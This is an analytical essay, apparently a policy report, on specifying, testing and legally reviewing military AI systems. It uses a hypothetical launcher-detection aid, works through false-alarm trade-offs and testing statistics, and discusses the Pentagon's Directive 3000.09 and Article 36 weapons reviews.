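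Finally, a failure may end up with no named decision-maker. Explaining it by saying "The technology was not yet mature" leaves out the person who approved the technology for that use. An investigator could do more with "The programme manager approved version 4 for night use although testers had tried it only by day." Annett and Giordano argue that responsibility spreads across designers, commanders and operators as autonomy increases. The Patriot shootdowns are an observed case of this, but they involved no learned software, and nobody blamed them on immature AI. To trace such a failure to the belief that AI matures by itself, investigators would need the documents in which officials gave their reasons for going ahead.

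### Planning as if AI stood still

The opposite mistake is to treat today's limits as permanent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from a specialist. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. In November METR measured up to 27 hours on harder tasks, so her January guess was low, but by less than she feared in March. If someone so close to the measurements had to reconsider within two months, a ministry should not expect one forecast to last through a programme.

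Major weapon programmes take so long that a requirement written around the limits of a 2026 model could force engineers to keep designing for those limits long after newer models have overcome them. Too much caution can also make a base less safe. This happens if an army refuses to reconsider software because an old version failed, when the new version would let a tired sentry catch more vehicles.

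Rules can go out of date as well. Annett and Giordano complained in a 2025 essay that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, rested on a view of AI that was already three to five years old. They recommended a review every two to three years. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years, so even that schedule looks slow for any rule that depends on what general models can do.

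Permissions need the same attention. Suppose an office lets a language model read its shared files when the model can only summarise one document on request. A later version, used through the same chat window, can work through thousands of files for hours and send what it finds to other programs. The official who approved the access did not consider these capabilities, and a review that checks only for changes in the permissions will miss them because the permissions are the same.

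A programme can avoid both mistakes by making each change of use depend on a trial result. The army might let a new camera model take over night watch only after the base's own operators have tried it in the dark and a named officer has then approved it. The sentry stays at the gate until then, and the trial can come early if models improve quickly.

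## Whether human intent can be set in requirements and design

A trial can only test a system against what people wanted it to do. Supporters of the four views first disagree about how much of that people can write down before building the system. Those who emphasise the whole lifecycle would settle a great deal in advance, but those who place control at the moment of use doubt that anyone can write orders for an attack whose circumstances are still unknown.

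Armed forces already use "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, method and end state of an operation, known as the commander's intent, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend this to machines, which would act on their own within bounds the commander sets. But in their table of command principles, the answer to whether commander's intent can apply to a machine is "Yes and No". A simple order translates well, but a broad mission contains implied tasks. A lieutenant fills these in from training and shared experience, while a machine has only what people wrote, set or taught it through data.

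Hepworth and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal for "advance control directives", which list the actions a system may take in foreseen situations. These are modelled on the documents in which patients state what care they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. The comparison also points to a weakness in the proposal, because doctors still have to interpret a patient's document when the patient falls ill in a way nobody foresaw.

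### Seven decisions before the first version

A hypothetical aid searches drone images for mobile missile launchers and flags suspicious vehicles for an analyst. Its team must make seven decisions, roughly in the order below, though the team often has to revisit an earlier decision because of a later one.

The team starts with the task. To "find launchers", the software must determine a fact, but to "find vehicles we may attack", it must also reach a legal conclusion. Sari and Evans (2026) draw this distinction in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*.

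The next step is to specify the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. A detection rate can become meaningless outside these conditions because of distribution shift. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes understanding the conditions as paramount, especially where safety is at stake. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends that each performance requirement state its operating conditions, including faults such as a degraded camera. The launcher requirement might cover daylight, light haze and a dirty lens. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) says the designers of the surrounding system should make sure that the model receives only inputs it was meant for. In this case, they would block night pictures.

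The team then divides the work between person and machine. An analyst who sees only the vehicles the aid flags can correct a false alarm but not a missed launcher. To catch misses, the team needs another source, such as radar or reports from the ground.

The fourth decision is what training data to use. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a system can misbehave even when its code is correct, because the training data determine much of the behavior that a specification would otherwise define. The data therefore need their own requirements. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) includes sources, access rights, volume, freshness and quality among these, each stated in a testable form. The launcher team might require a minimum number of pictures of launchers under nets, and of decoys, with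 two people agreeing on every label.

Fifth, someone has to decide which errors are acceptable, but before training nobody knows for certain what the aid can achieve. An interview study by Vogelsang and Borg, cited in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, found that people who write requirements for learned systems need to judge achievable performance before they make commitments. An early experiment with a few hundred pictures may keep a programme from signing a contract that no supplier can fulfil.

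The sixth decision is about the display. Sari and Evans analyse an imaginary case from a British defence toolkit, in which a commander orders a strike on an AI system's recommendation. The system has used flawed data or analysis about civilian movements and does not show how uncertain its conclusions are. Sari and Evans hold that designers must give operators whatever information they need to satisfy themselves that the system works lawfully. They add that a poor display does not reduce the commander's duties.

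Last, the team provides a way to stop the system. Anyone can switch off the launcher aid, but flags already sent to an artillery unit stay in its queue unless the designers have added a way to recall them. For an uncrewed aircraft, the team also has to decide what the aircraft does when the radio link fails and nobody can order it to stop.

### Missed launchers and false alarms

The fifth decision looks technical, and a team can easily leave it to the supplier. A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what the supplier would then be deciding.

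Suppose the aid scans 10,000 vehicles in a day, of which 100 are launchers. It gives each vehicle a score and flags those above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of launchers it flags, and specificity is the share of other vehicles it does not flag. The table compares two thresholds for the same model, with one analyst working eight hours.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
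| Specificity | 98% | 99.8% |
| Launchers flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 20 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 198 | about 20 |
| Total flags | 293 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 80% |
| Analyst's time per flag | about 98 seconds | about 288 seconds |

The low threshold finds 15 more launchers and raises about 178 more false alarms, or roughly 12 for each extra launcher. An engineer can calculate this ratio but cannot say whether it is acceptable. If the launchers threaten a city and a flag leads only to a second look, 12 false alarms per extra launcher may be acceptable. If a strike quickly follows a flag, each false alarm could lead to an attack on a civilian lorry.

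The threshold also affects how long the analyst can spend on each flag. At the low threshold, one analyst has 98 seconds per flag, which may be enough to study the picture but not to request another. Three analysts would have about 295 seconds per flag, so an army can recover the time by adding staff. If a requirement fixes the threshold but not the staffing, the quality of the human check depends on whoever draws up the duty roster.

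The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common launchers are. If the army moves the aid to a district with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the low threshold produces about 200 false alarms and nine or ten correct flags. Fewer than one flag in twenty is correct, although the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. An analyst who has dismissed twenty flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. The requirement should therefore state how common the team expects launchers to be.

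A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The low threshold classifies 98.0% of the vehicles correctly and the high one 99.6%. An aid that never flagged anything would be useless but would still score 99%, because 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles are not launchers. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, want testers of a face-recognition weapon to ask, "What does a recognition rate of 96% mean exactly?" A buyer who cannot answer that question has not yet specified how the system must perform.

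No single threshold will suit every mission. A programme could fix the permitted range in the requirements, name the officer who may move the threshold within it, and have the software record each change. Designers would then set the limits, and the officer would decide for each mission how to balance false positives against false negatives.

### Turning policy into requirements

Official policies rarely contain numbers like these. They call for "appropriate" judgement or "responsible" use, which engineers cannot test. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), of the US Navy's federally funded research centre, CNA, tried to address this problem for the navy in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*. Their team collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. After removing duplicates and concerns outside the study's scope, they sorted the remaining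 565 "risk elements" into 13 dimensions.

| Dimension | What the programme has to settle |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Whether developers, commanders and operators use words in the same sense |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Who answers for each component at every moment |
| Degree of autonomy | Whether users can adjust it as the acceptable risk changes |
| Necessity of autonomy | Whether its advantage justifies the added risk |
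| Command and control | How to keep control, and how the system fails safely without it |
| Protected persons and objects | Whether any are present, and whether the system can identify them |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Where the data, software and hardware came from, and who handled them |
| Operational audit logs | What the system sensed and did, and how operators responded |
| Human-machine teaming | How people exercise judgement, especially over force |
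| Test and evaluation adequacy | How well trials represent the expected environment |
| Training and education | Whether everyone involved understands the system well enough |
| Mission duration and extent | Whether time or distance makes the earlier risk assessment invalid |
| Civil and natural rights | How systems other than lethal weapons protect rights and limit bias |

Each risk element is a question, such as whether the system can communicate malfunctions to its operator. An engineer can turn that into "The system shall report malfunctions to the operator" and put it in a contract, but someone still has to specify which malfunctions must be reported, how quickly the report must arrive and over what connection. A commander can ask the same question before a mission, when the enemy may be jamming that connection.

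Stumborg and colleagues say their approach can turn ethics from subjective principles into "measurable and testable contractual obligations". But they deleted concerns from their list that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on, which weakens that claim. The list shows that engineers can specify a great many ethical concerns, but not that they can specify all of them. How often a concern appears in the documents also does not show how important it is. Only two of the documents mentioned the ability to recognise a surrender, and the team declined to rank the elements because their importance depends on the mission.

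The researchers also did not intend every element to be a requirement. A programme manager may lack the money for a link that resists jamming, which leaves the fleet to bear the risk. But the researchers do recommend making the presence of features that enable ethical use a "key performance parameter", the Pentagon's term for an attribute it considers critical or essential. That would make the features harder to drop when costs rise.

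Conn and colleagues start from the machine's functions rather than policy. They argue that "autonomous weapon" is too broad a category to assess, because a single system may plan its own route, which few people object to, but also use face recognition to choose targets, which many do. They propose a public database with four entries for each function: what it is, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developers of a particular system would keep a fuller, probably secret record with eleven entries, adding the internal and external components and the risks at each stage from design and procurement to testing, training and deployment.

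The worked example, face recognition, shows a risk that a review of the whole weapon could miss. Someone must choose the target before the system recognises that person in the field, so the design depends on nothing important changing in between, but by then the target may be wounded or surrendering. It also matters what face recognition is combined with, because it has different uses on a locked phone and on a drone that navigates well. The method gives reviewers good questions but no criteria for which answers should stop a project.

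### Looking for failures at the design stage

Requirements describe what should happen. Engineers at the British company Synoptix have proposed a way to search a design for what could go wrong between the person and the machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, set out five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
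2. Mark each point at which one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each of those points.
4. Adapt the failures to the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list has two parts. The first covers how the designer's intent compares with the user's, along with misuse, abuse and disuse. The second covers the machine's output, including its accuracy, bias and stability, how the machine handles uncertainty, and how it performs near the limits of its design conditions.

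Larwood and colleagues try this on an imaginary airport, where software recommends the order in which aircraft land. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the recommended order may keep changing, or the controller may not understand it in time. A controller who repeatedly meets such problems may start to ignore the software or, in one form of automation bias, follow it without understanding it.

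The launcher aid could fail in the same way. As the drone circles, a lorry's score may hover around the threshold, making its flag appear and disappear. Designers can keep the list stable by removing a flag only when the score falls well below the level that raised it. This change is much easier to make during design than after analysts have learned to distrust the list.

There is no evidence yet that the method finds more failures than an ordinary design review. It also depends on analysts imagining the failure, and its authors say their list is not exhaustive. Among other remedies, they propose warning users when the system nears the edge of its operating conditions, but they concede that software may have difficulty detecting that edge. They describe the validation of operating conditions as an open research question. This is a serious limitation in war because the enemy partly determines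 the conditions.

### Whether engineers can specify a legal judgement

Engineers can write requirements for flags, logs and radio links, but it is much harder to write them for proportionality, the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, think engineers can encode at least part of targeting law. In their design each legal test has its own module, and the commander chooses which tests to delegate. Machine learning might classify what the sensors detect, while explicit rules would handle the legal tests so that a reviewer could follow them afterwards. In simplified form, the proportionality module allows an attack only if

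A / H ≥ p

Here A is the expected military advantage, H is the expected harm to civilians, and p is the lowest ratio at which the harm does not count as excessive.

Some legal comparisons do not need p. Suppose a strike on a launcher would probably injure six civilians at two in the afternoon and one at two in the morning, with the same military advantage. A program can select the night strike by ranking the harm alone. To determine whether one injury is excessive, it also needs a value for p and a value for the launcher that is comparable with injuries. Zurek and colleagues accept that reasonable commanders could disagree about hard cases, such as an enemy high command meeting in a hotel or a museum. A person would have to choose the value of p, which the formula would then apply consistently.

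Sari and Evans deny that proportionality can be reduced to a formula, because assessing it requires weighing things that have no common measure. They find a similar problem with the simpler duty to verify a target. Lawyers may require a high level of certainty, but there is no agreement on whether that means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. They would still let a commander delegate a narrower task, such as estimating how many civilians an attack would affect, and then make the rest of the assessment personally.

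Assaad and Dorsey, writing for Perry World House, are more doubtful. They observe that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage estimates into these systems, and that "arguably this is not technically possible". Taylor Woodcock, whose research is summarised in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), concluded that decision-support systems could not make the contextual and value-based judgements involved. That finding concerned the software of 2023, and models have improved greatly since. The lack of a common measure is a stronger objection because better software would not supply one.

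Supporters of encoding can fairly reply that human commanders have no agreed p either, and that the law accepts their decisions if they are reasonable. A model that reproduced the choices of experienced commanders might be at least as consistent as they are. But it would have learned from attacks in which other people weighed different facts, and the officer who relied on it would still have to consider all other reasonably available information.

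Attempts to quantify proportionality show how much the result depends on assumptions. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a cyberattack on an air defence network and calculates a proportionality score from factors that include trust, expertise and mental workload. The score was positive for only 44% of the mission, so the simulated planners had to delay, abandon or change the attack. The result is cautious, but the law of war does not define a passing score, and different starting values for trust or expertise could have changed the outcome.

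People can also give a number more authority than it was meant to have. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* discusses the American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The cut-off determined who made the decision, not how many deaths were lawful, yet a commander could come to treat any figure below it as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018. Software makes it more tempting to set such figures because, as *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* points out, AI needs clearer parameters than targeting law provides.

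Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, proposes a division of labour in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022). Lawyers and programmers would first identify the facts that matter under the relevant rule. The software would then make a prediction and report its confidence, and a military lawyer would apply the legal test. She expects the work to make officials agree beforehand on which law applies, which would be useful even if they never fielded the software. She also suggests showing only high-confidence recommendations. In the launcher example, that would mean using the high threshold and missing 20 launchers, so her design still requires a choice about which errors to accept.

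A newer proposal would put more of the order itself into software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a mission plan as a "smart legal instrument", with clauses that software checks when an AI agent acts. Software can readily check a clause such as "no strikes east of the river" by comparing two positions on a map. To check a clause that forbids excessive harm, it would need the missing p. The paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

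Engineers can therefore specify which facts a system must report, which options it must rank and which limits it must stay within, and leave the final weighing to a commander. Even then, the state must tell them what it believes the law requires. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the British policy JSP 936 and only three on law. Some companies develop military AI with private money before the ministry has stated any requirement, so they must guess what level of certainty a lawful system must reach. If they guess wrong, the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system that its forces cannot safely assume is lawful to use.

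## Whether testing can show that a learned system is fit to field

Once a ministry has decided what it wants from a system, testers must check whether the system provides it. A learned component has no written rules to read, so they observe its behavior in a sample of cases and infer how it will behave in the rest. That inference depends at least as much on how they chose the sample as on its size.

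### From stored pictures to a live exercise

Testing usually moves from trials that a computer can run in huge numbers to realistic ones that an army can run only a few times. For the aid that searches drone images for missile launchers, it would start with held-out data, which are labelled pictures that the developers kept out of training. A computer can score the aid on a million of them overnight, and a model that has merely memorised its training examples will score poorly. But the held-out pictures usually come from the same flights, cameras and season as the training pictures, so a good score shows only that the aid can handle similar pictures. The scores also become less reliable as developers reuse the set. If they try fifty versions of the aid on it and keep the best, they have in effect started to train on it, so testers need a second set that the developers never see.

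Simulation lets engineers create scenes nobody has photographed, such as launchers in dawn fog, and change one condition at a time until the aid starts to miss the launchers. But a simulation includes only what they thought to model. Assaad and Dorsey, writing for Perry World House, argue that no simulator can fully reproduce a battlefield, because it is almost impossible to assemble data on every aspect of one. They are especially wary of operations among civilians. Testers can stage some of the simulated scenes on a training range and compare the results, but the scenes for which they most need the simulator are too rare or dangerous to stage.

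In integration tests, engineers connect the aid to the real drone, radio link and display. The link may compress the pictures and blur details the model relies on. A flag that arrives 40 seconds late may mark a place the lorry has already left. Neither fault would appear in a test of the model alone.

Trials with operators come next, followed by an operational test, in which a unit uses the finished system in realistic conditions while other soldiers play an enemy trying to defeat it. This test comes closest to war, but it produces the fewest cases. A two-week exercise might give the unit 30 chances to find a launcher. Even if the unit finds it every time, the true miss rate could be almost 10%.

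### How much a run without failures proves

That last figure comes from a short calculation. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)^n

Testers look for the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

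p ≈ 3 / n

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If any failures occur, they need more trials to support the same bound.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 475 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,750 | about 6,300 |
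| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,500 | about 63,000 |

Such a bound means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. People can easily misread it as a 95% chance that the system is good enough. Suppose a supplier submits twenty versions, each exactly at a limit of one failure in 1,000 cases. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and a ministry that looks only at that version's record will see 3,000 trials without a failure. A programme that releases a version every fortnight could submit twenty in under ten months.

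Good systems can also fail this test. A system that fails once in 3,000 cases has a third of the permitted failure rate, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Supporters of early fielding have a point here, because soldiers would go without a useful system through bad luck alone. Allowing up to two failures in 6,300 trials raises this system's chance of passing to about 65% without lowering the standard, but the ministry has to pay for about twice as many trials.

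Outsiders can seldom do these calculations for a learned military system because, as Lucy Suchman pointed out, armed forces do not publish the details. The Patriot's record in Iraq illustrates how uncertain a rate estimated from a small count is, although the record does not come from a trial and the software was not learned. Two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, which is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 2% and 52%.

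### Why "representative" is the weak word

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they are representative, which means that they resemble service in both kind and proportion.

Independence can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose testers report 10,000 pictures without an error, but the pictures come from ten flights of 1,000 each. Pictures from one flight have the same light, terrain and camera, so the second adds less information than the first. Statisticians use a rough correction:

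effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of pictures, m is the number from each flight, and r measures how alike pictures from one flight are, from 0 to 1. If r is only 0.1, the 10,000 pictures are equivalent to about 99 independent trials, and the bound rises from about 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 33.

Representativeness is harder to fix because the enemy can change what the system encounters. Suppose the launcher aid wrongly classifies one vehicle in 2,000 on open ground and one in 20 under camouflage nets. If 1% of the test vehicles are under nets, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, and the aid may pass. If the enemy then puts half its vehicles under nets, the rate rises to about 1 in 40, even though the model is unchanged and the testers correctly measured the rate for the mix they tested.

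When Ukraine first used Excalibur shells, they were 70% effective, and a trial of 100 shells would have estimated that figure to within about nine percentage points. Russian jamming then reduced their effectiveness to 6%. A larger trial under the original conditions would have made the first estimate more precise, but it would not have predicted this drop.

Testers can try to anticipate the enemy. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires tests to show that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A team that plays the enemy for two weeks will find some of those countermeasures, but a real enemy may find more because it has months to look, captured equipment to study and a stronger motive.

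An update can invalidate a test result even if the enemy does nothing. Retraining may adjust parameters throughout a model, so a version that has learned to find launchers in snow may have become worse at finding them in sand. The 3,000 clean trials tested only the old version. Running stored pictures through the new version costs almost nothing, so it is the obvious first check. But testers cannot replay a live flight by a drone that steers towards what it detects, because the new version would have flown elsewhere and recorded different images. At ten live trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. A programme that updates every 90 days can finish only 900 before the next version arrives. If all 900 are clean, they support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 300.

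### Testing people and machine together

The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a trial without operators leaves out some of the failures it is supposed to measure.

The launcher aid shows how large that part can be. At its low threshold, it flags 95 launchers and 198 other vehicles a day. If alert analysts accept 90% of the correct flags and reject 90% of the false alarms, they pass on about 86 launchers and 20 other vehicles, so 81% of the flags that reach the artillery are correct. If tired analysts accept 95% of the correct flags but reject only half of the false alarms, they pass on about 90 launchers and 99 other vehicles, and the share falls to 48%, even though a report on the model alone would be identical in both cases.

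Testers can find out what the aid contributes by comparing analysts alone, the aid alone, and the two together. The comparison with unaided people matters because bad advice can make people perform worse, as random advice did in the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues.

It is harder to test whether analysts catch rare mistakes. If a better version of the aid makes one serious error in every 1,000 flags, an analyst who sees 300 flags a day will see an error about every three days, and a two-day trial will more likely than not contain none. Testers can insert errors deliberately, but only a few, or the analyst will be on guard. They also need enough analysts, because 3,000 decisions by six people are evidence mainly about those six. The decisions are even weaker evidence about other analysts if the six helped to build the software.

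The directive, like the upper levels of the human readiness scale, requires evidence about users before fielding. The approving officials must verify that displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgement over force. They must also verify that trained operators can readily understand the display, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. A trial with ordinary crews under pressure might have shown that putting Patriot launchers on ready status could start an unintended engagement.

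### Assurance cases

No one of these tests is enough to justify fielding a system, so someone has to combine the results. One way to do this is with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building military AI programmes around assurance cases. The researchers work at the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

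The main claim is the same for every system. While it operates within its defined scope, it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The team then breaks this into smaller claims that it can support with evidence. For the launcher aid, they might be:

- In daylight and light haze, the aid flags at least 95% of launchers. The evidence is the score on unseen pictures and the results from the training range.
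- Analysts with a normal workload reject at least 90% of false alarms. The evidence is the operator trial.
- The system blocks pictures taken outside the permitted conditions. The evidence is a test in which engineers feed it night pictures and simulate a dirty lens.
- The enemy cannot easily disguise a launcher as a lorry. The evidence is an exercise with a team that tries to do so.

If nobody has run the last exercise, a reviewer will see that a claim lacks evidence. Under ordinary practice the gap might be less visible, because separate offices check safety, security, performance and law, each against its own list. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a security team might look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts. Both would do their jobs, but nobody would check whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by altering what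 its camera sees.

Their process has three phases. While preparing, the team writes the claims and decides what evidence to gather and who will review it. The team then tests the system, fixes the problems it finds and tests again until the people responsible accept the main claim. After fielding, the team monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals, after any major change, and whenever the team identifies a possible new risk. Acceptance therefore depends on monitoring and reassessment continuing for as long as the system is in use.

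Kapusta and colleagues expect this to save time, since a team could use one set of evidence for several offices instead of repeating tests for each. That is plausible, but they do not report a programme that has tried it. They also leave the hardest decisions to others, namely what level of performance or risk is acceptable, which test methods to use and who fills each role. Under the framework, a system counts as "assured" when the relevant people are confident enough to accept the argument, but they may be confident for bad reasons. For example, a programme manager who writes the claims and chooses the reviewers could produce a case that looks complete but has a gap nobody was asked to look for.

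### Senior review of autonomous weapons

For some autonomous weapons, the evidence goes to top Pentagon officials. Three must approve the weapon before formal development, which for major programmes begins at Milestone B, and three must approve it again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
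| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | The programme has demonstrated this with the actual displays, training and doctrine |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action | Testers have assessed performance in those conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate condition | Someone is watching for changes in the environment, data and use |
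| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The officials first judge a design and a test plan, when changes are cheap, and judge the results later. The directive gives them no failure rate to apply. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and leaves others to set the numbers.

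Several kinds of weapon do not need this review. One exemption covers operator-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery protecting a base in automatic mode would probably qualify, although the Patriot is the best-documented example of the problems such a review should catch. Exempt weapons still need testing and the ordinary approvals, and programmes should document the reason for the exemption.

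Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. A weapon's place in this group can depend on a rule about its use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Commanders are not allowed to switch an exempt weapon to an unapproved autonomous use. If jamming later makes a commander want such a use, the officials who must approve it will first ask whether anyone has tested the weapon that way.

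The directive does not cover software that is not itself part of a weapon system, so the senior officials might never review the launcher aid, even if an artillery unit fires at whatever it flags. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This change would bring the review closer to where errors begin, but it would also give a few very senior people many more systems to review.

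A changed weapon needs both approvals again if it falls outside the earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a guide for Pentagon programmes, treats new functions, training data from outside the original scope and drift as reasons to update a system's assessments, and such changes can restart the senior review. Neither text gives a threshold. If engineers retrain a model on twice as much data without changing its purpose, someone has to decide whether its algorithm differs substantially, and a team in a hurry has reason to decide that it does not. Officials could reduce the temptation by approving a specific version for specific targets and conditions, with error limits that any successor must also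 meet.

Changes that do not need a new senior review still need testing. The directive's testing rules focus on critical safety features and on "operating states", such as searching, tracking or attacking. Testers examine any new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. These rules suit conventional control software, but a retrained model may go through the same states as the previous version and attack different vehicles, so testers also have to compare the targets that the two versions select.

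The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. A provision recorded by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and to give its rationale and expected duration. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, so the public cannot tell how often the review has stopped a weapon.

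### The 2026 order to revise the directive

These rules may be about to change, or may already have changed. As of March, their latest update dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June President Trump ordered a new update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Whether Hegseth met the deadline is unconfirmed.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for both faster adoption and more testing. Officials must submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days and plan a test range, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum also defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can look for failures in such conditions, but the 3/n bound does not apply there, because they cannot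 draw a representative sample from unspecified conditions.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit that risk if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement. The new text did not yet exist when he wrote.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft defence bill of 10 June would also set criteria for testing and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers need this repository because a near miss in one programme can become a test case in another. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against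 adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon has asked this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Legal review and software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy, which covers modifications as well as purchases. Assaad and Dorsey think the duty arguably binds all states as customary law.

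Lawyers depend on testers for much of this work. To decide whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, they need to know how often it confuses the two and under which conditions.

Legal review works best for a weapon that has one purpose and doesn't change, but dual-use software may have several purposes and change over time. Suppose an army buys a program that counts people in street pictures, built for traffic planners, and uses it to estimate how many civilians are near a target. The supplier may have tested the program honestly but not for counting people indoors, at night or in shelters. The lawyer then has to review a military use for which the supplier never collected evidence.

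Replacing a model can also make a legal review out of date, because an opinion on version 4 does not establish that version 5 is lawful. Frozen models are an exception to Perry World House's description of learned models as inherently dynamic, but people replace them too. Assaad and Dorsey suggest that states may need continuous or repeated reviews. Lawyers could not repeat the full review for every monthly release, so they would need to agree in advance which changes require a new one. A version that meets the same error limits in the same use might need only a check of its test results, while a version intended for a new kind of target should go back to the lawyers.

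A system's use can also move beyond what its legal review covered, even if the software doesn't change. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey write that operators' experiments later turned it towards targeting. They call this "intention creep". The lawyers need someone in the unit to tell them about the new use, but operators who have found a helpful shortcut may not think of it as a legal matter.

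Even an up-to-date review can rest on a wrong assumption about how people will use a system. Assaad and Dorsey accept that Israel's Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and they attribute the problem mainly to how people used them. A lawyer can approve a target-proposing system on the assumption that officers will verify each target. That assumption is wrong if a headquarters produces proposals faster than its officers can check them. The review could guard against this by including a maximum number of targets per officer, which a commander can check every day.

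### Whether existing methods are enough

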